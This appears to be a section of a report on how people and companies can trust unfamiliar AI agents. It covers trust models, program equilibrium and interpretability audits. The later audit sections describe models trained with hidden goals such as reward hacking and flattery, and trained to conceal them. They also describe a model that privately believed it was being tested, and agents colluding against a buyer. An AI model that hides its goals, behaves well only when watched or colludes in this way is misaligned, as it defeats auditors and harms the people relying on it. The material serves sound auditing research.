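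Falcone and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a doctor. The table gives average scores, where 1 means always choosing the best one available. A dental operation matches one speciality, cancer treatment draws on two, and an infection has no matching speciality.

| How the trustor chooses | Dental operation | Cancer | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| By past results only | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
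| By visible categories only | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| By categories and past results | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The trustor who relied only on past results had to try every doctor and took about 100 rounds to settle on the best. On tasks with one matching speciality, the trustor who also used categories took about 25 rounds, because she tried only suitable candidates. Once both had found the best doctor, they did equally well. Using categories therefore only made the search faster, which matters most where agents don't stay long. The advantage was smaller when the categories fitted the task badly. For an infection, her search took about 75 rounds, and her average score was no better than that of a trustor who used categories alone.

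These results better support using categories to judge skill than to judge loyalty. The temperaments covered caution, attention and availability, and no doctor gained anything by cheating a patient. Falcone and colleagues also assumed that the visible signs were never deceptive. This assumption is the hardest to defend among strangers, because a fraudulent agent will choose the sign that people trust. Bacharach and Gambetta were concerned with such mimics, and argued that a sign is good evidence only if an untrustworthy agent would find it too difficult or expensive to copy.

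Venanzi and colleagues extended the approach to groups whose relevance the trustor doesn't know in advance, such as men and women or the young and old. The trustor learns from experience whether membership predicts success at a task, so she can use what she learned from a doctor who has left to judge one who has just arrived. The researchers compare this learning to how people form prejudices, and it carries the same risk, since a few bad results could count against every later member of a group.

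For software agents, the most informative category might be the underlying language model or the company that trained it. But Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments, outsiders can't observe which agents share a model. The signs they can see, such as a name or a list of claimed skills, are usually the easiest to copy.

### One owner, a shared agreement, or neither

Reid and colleagues prepared their framework for the Australian government and published it in August 2026. They classify systems by the rules that any two agents in a system are certain to share, and for each class they say what trust between the agents' owners can be based on.

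| Setting | Who governs the agents | Basis of trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Provenance: the organisation knows where every agent came from | Agents that process claims inside an insurance company |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under an agreed set of rules | Mediation by the agreement and shared infrastructure | Agents that compete on price in an online marketplace |
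| Open environment | No central authority | Verification, or no trust at all | A customer's personal agent that contacts an unfamiliar company |

The framework comes from a review of research and conversations with selected companies, so it organises the problem without testing which arrangement works. It fits the difficulty of understanding unfamiliar agents well. A single owner can give all its agents the same message format and test them together. Organisations under a shared agreement can define terms such as "deadline" in advance and require joint tests. In an open system, a company may know neither the design nor the purpose of the agent it is dealing with.

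An agent's origin is weaker evidence about its goals than the table might suggest, since Anthropic's own models have taken unintended actions. But an owner, unlike an outsider, has the authority to inspect, correct and switch off its agents.

Reid and colleagues recommend that companies in open environments treat unfamiliar agents as untrusted by default. A company can give its own agent a narrow task and few tools, so that a hostile agent can't make it do much harm. A company that needs a more flexible agent can limit how much the agent spends and how often it acts, and deal with other agents only through infrastructure that checks identities and claims. Some agents can also adopt shared standards voluntarily, though Reid and colleagues say the registries and reputation systems this requires are largely immature.

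These precautions spare a company from having to infer a stranger's goals. But a company with a policy of distrust treats an honest agent with unusual conventions like a fraudulent one, so the company and the honest agent both miss trades that would have gone well.

Some companies may also be in an open environment without realising it. A business that built its booking service for human customers may now be dealing with AI browsers and personal agents that nobody in the company chose or tested. The traveller also deals with unfamiliar agents. She can give one a card with a $450 limit, which caps how much it can steal, but she can't similarly limit what it does with her passport number.

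## What inspecting an agent's program or internals can add

Many combinations of goals and abilities can produce the same behaviour, but an agent that ranks flights by commission must do so somewhere in its program. A traveller who could read the program might not have to guess the agent's goal. Game theorists have studied the ideal case, in which agents read each other's programs before they act.

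### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two programmers who each submit a program to a shared computer. Each program determines whether the public can use its owner's disk space. Allowing public use counts as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma played once. The table gives example payoffs, with the owner of program 1 first.

| | Program 2 cooperates | Program 2 defects |
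|---|---|---|
| Program 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Program 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A program that simply names an action should defect, since this earns its owner 1 more whatever the other program does. But a program is also a file that other programs can read, so a programmer can submit this instead:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both programmers submit it, each gets 2. If one switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the unchanged program defects and the programmer who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

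Tennenholtz also proved a version for any number of players. Programs that punish any departure from an agreed text can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the most it could get if all the others did their worst to it.

Unlike tit-for-tat, the exact-copy program needs no record of past behavior and no future dealings. It also doesn't require guessing the other owner's goals. That owner may be entirely selfish, because the text of their program determines how it will act.

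### Why exact copies are not enough

The arrangement fails if the programs differ in any way. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. The original program then defects against the new one.

Suppose five companies each supply 20 of the 100 agents in a market, and each company has written the rule in its own way. Every agent will cooperate with the 19 others from its own company and defect against the remaining 80, although all 100 follow the same policy. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare this to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques" in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to check each one by hand and recheck it after every update.

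A program can also run the other program and see what it does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs treat two opponents alike if they act alike. But if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. To avoid this, each program can cooperate immediately 5% of the time and run the other only in the remaining cases. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 levels on average, though a program that always defects can exploit such a program 5% of the time.

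### Cooperation based on proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would be true if they were provable. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the theorem guarantees that it can also prove the statement itself. The argument has three steps:

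1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same holds the other way round.
2. So if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true, and the system can prove this conditional statement.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different systems of logic. So proof solves the problem of the added comment, but only for programs simple enough to prove things about.

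The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A practical FairBot could only search for proofs up to some length. Even then, it couldn't simply try every string, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols. It would also defect against cooperative programs if they were too complicated for its search to prove that they cooperate.

Small differences in design can also matter. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled what happens when a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. No opponent can exploit the first program, so it must be the one that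 defects. The second cooperates and gets the worst payoff, however long it searches for a proof.

A proof that an agent will cooperate also doesn't show that it has goodwill. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. A seller that worked this way would deal fairly with a buyer who can read its code and cheat one who trusts everybody.

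Cooperation between two agents can also harm a third. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs in simulated prisoner's dilemmas cooperated more as they got more information about each other, and the team treats this as a warning. If a booking agent and an airline's agent can read each other's programs, they may find it easier to agree on an expensive ticket.

### Looking inside a trained model

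FairBot's rule is written in its code. A language model's code mostly describes how to multiply and add billions of numbers, called weights, which the training process sets, and it contains no line such as "favour the sponsor". An inspector who has the weights can calculate exactly how the model will respond to any message, but she still faces Wooldridge's problem of working out which beliefs, if any, to attribute to a program.

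Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents. Their work could distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Suppose the booking agent buys the expensive flight. If an inspector found signs that it had registered the cheaper fare and gave weight to the commission, she could largely rule out an honest mistake. She would still have to assume something about which internal patterns count as beliefs or goals, but she would have evidence beyond the agent's choices.

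In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find a goal deliberately hidden in a language model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the model as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The motivation was a form of reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in training instead of doing the job well. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this motivation.

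*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective. One technique from the study makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

The result shows that people can sometimes recover a hidden goal from a trained model, but it covers only one model, whose makers knew there was something to find. In a similar game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, inspectors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify which ones were hiding their abilities.

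### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in all.

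The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows how often it succeeded with ordinary chat alone and with some of the extra tools.

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from many varied openings | No | 58.0% |
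| The model writes the user's messages, in many varied settings | No | 53.2% |
| The investigator supplies the first words of many replies | No | 51.6% |
| The investigator pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, a second language model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat. Pushing models towards honesty did harm because they admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

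Inspecting internals helped with some models. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can often interpret, showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. With this hint, the investigator succeeded eight times. But the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts by supplying the first words of the model's replies, which required no access to its internals.

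The success rate depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

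These figures could overstate how well real audits would work, because researchers implanted each behaviour deliberately and narrowly, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. But the investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better. The test also doesn't show how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model tested had an implanted behaviour.

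### Turning internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more direct method. At each point in its work, a language model's state is a long list of numbers called an activation. The method trains two copies of the model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

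During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. This is useful evidence for a trustor who worries that an agent behaves well only when observed. AI investigators with this tool were also better than those without it at finding the hidden motivation in Claude Haiku 3.5, and could find it without seeing the model's training data.

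However, the training rewards descriptions for helping to recover the numbers, not for being true or complete, so a description could earn a high reward and still mislead a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to check the cases they reported.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports good progress on translating models' internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team is doing this work partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving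 problems this way, so people can learn less from reading what it writes.

### Why this helps little among strangers

Anthropic can use these methods on Claude because it owns the weights. An airline has little reason to give a customer's agent access to its sales agent's internals, which may contain trade secrets or help an attacker. Even the most successful tools in the 56-model test need control over the raw text the model receives, which a customer typing into a chat window doesn't have.

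The methods also depend on the agent's design. The text descriptions come from two copies of the model under inspection, so an inspector needs that model and time to train the copies. The method would not work on an airline's 20-year-old script. As the results from the 56 models showed, a tool that works on one model may also fail on another that has the same behaviour but learned it differently.

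A buyer without access to an agent's internals can only test it from outside, which may achieve little. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each agent can change its action in any way without changing what the other agent observes, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither could inspect the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both defect. Tests have this weakness if an agent can tell them from real purchases.

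### Proof of which program is running

A buyer may not know which model she is using, because a company could replace an expensive model with a cheaper one whose answers might still look competent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that can detect this. The company publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a cryptographic proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can use the proof to check that the model with those weights produced the reply, without seeing the weights.

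Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Producing one takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing time on graphics chips as answering normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, far less than most real conversations. Some processors offer a different kind of certificate, which shows that nobody has tampered with the software running on them.

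Neither certificate shows what the program is trying to do. A fingerprint of the weights also leaves out the owner's instructions, which can matter just as much. In the flight test, a short request from the user changed what the models recommended, though their weights stayed the same. To check a reply, the traveller would need to see everything the model had read, including instructions the airline may want to keep secret.

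### Inspectors who vouch for an agent

One reply is that a trusted third party, rather than the traveller, could inspect the agent in confidence and publish only a verdict, much as an accountant audits a company's books. This could be valuable in a case like the postcard seller's, where the buyer put the chance that the seller was an opportunist at one in ten before paying $5,000 for the painting.

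Suppose the seller is an AI agent, and an inspector catches some share of opportunists and never accuses an honest seller. The table shows what the buyer should conclude if the seller passes. The second and third rows use two success rates from the 56-model test, 22% for the hardest models and 58% for the best tool.

| Share of opportunists the inspector catches | Chance that a seller who passes is honest | Buyer's average result |
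|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 90.0% | Loses $50 |
| 22% | 92.0% | Gains $61 |
| 58% | 95.5% | Gains $255 |
| 95% | 99.4% | Gains $470 |

Even a poor inspection can therefore make the purchase worthwhile because, unlike the postcard sales, it provides evidence about what the seller would do when cheating is profitable.

To justify such confidence, though, an inspector would first have to show that the agent she inspected is the one now in use, with the same weights, instructions and tools. Certificates would help here, and Infobae lists this among the uses Anthropic proposes for its system. She would have to repeat the inspection after any update that could change the agent's goals.

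She would also need to know how often her methods succeed on agents of the same kind. She could measure this by testing them on a mix of models, some with hidden goals chosen by someone else and some with none, so that false accusations would count against her. The success rate might not last, because owners who want to cheat can train their agents against a known inspection. The models with stronger training against confession were harder for the investigator to read.

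Finally, buyers would need a reason to believe that the inspector reports what she finds. If sellers choose and pay her, she may lose business by failing their agents. A buyer who relies on an inspector has to judge the inspector's skill and motives instead of the seller's. That is probably easier, because an inspector can build a track record by examining many agents over many years, but the buyer may not discover a false verdict until after paying the seller.
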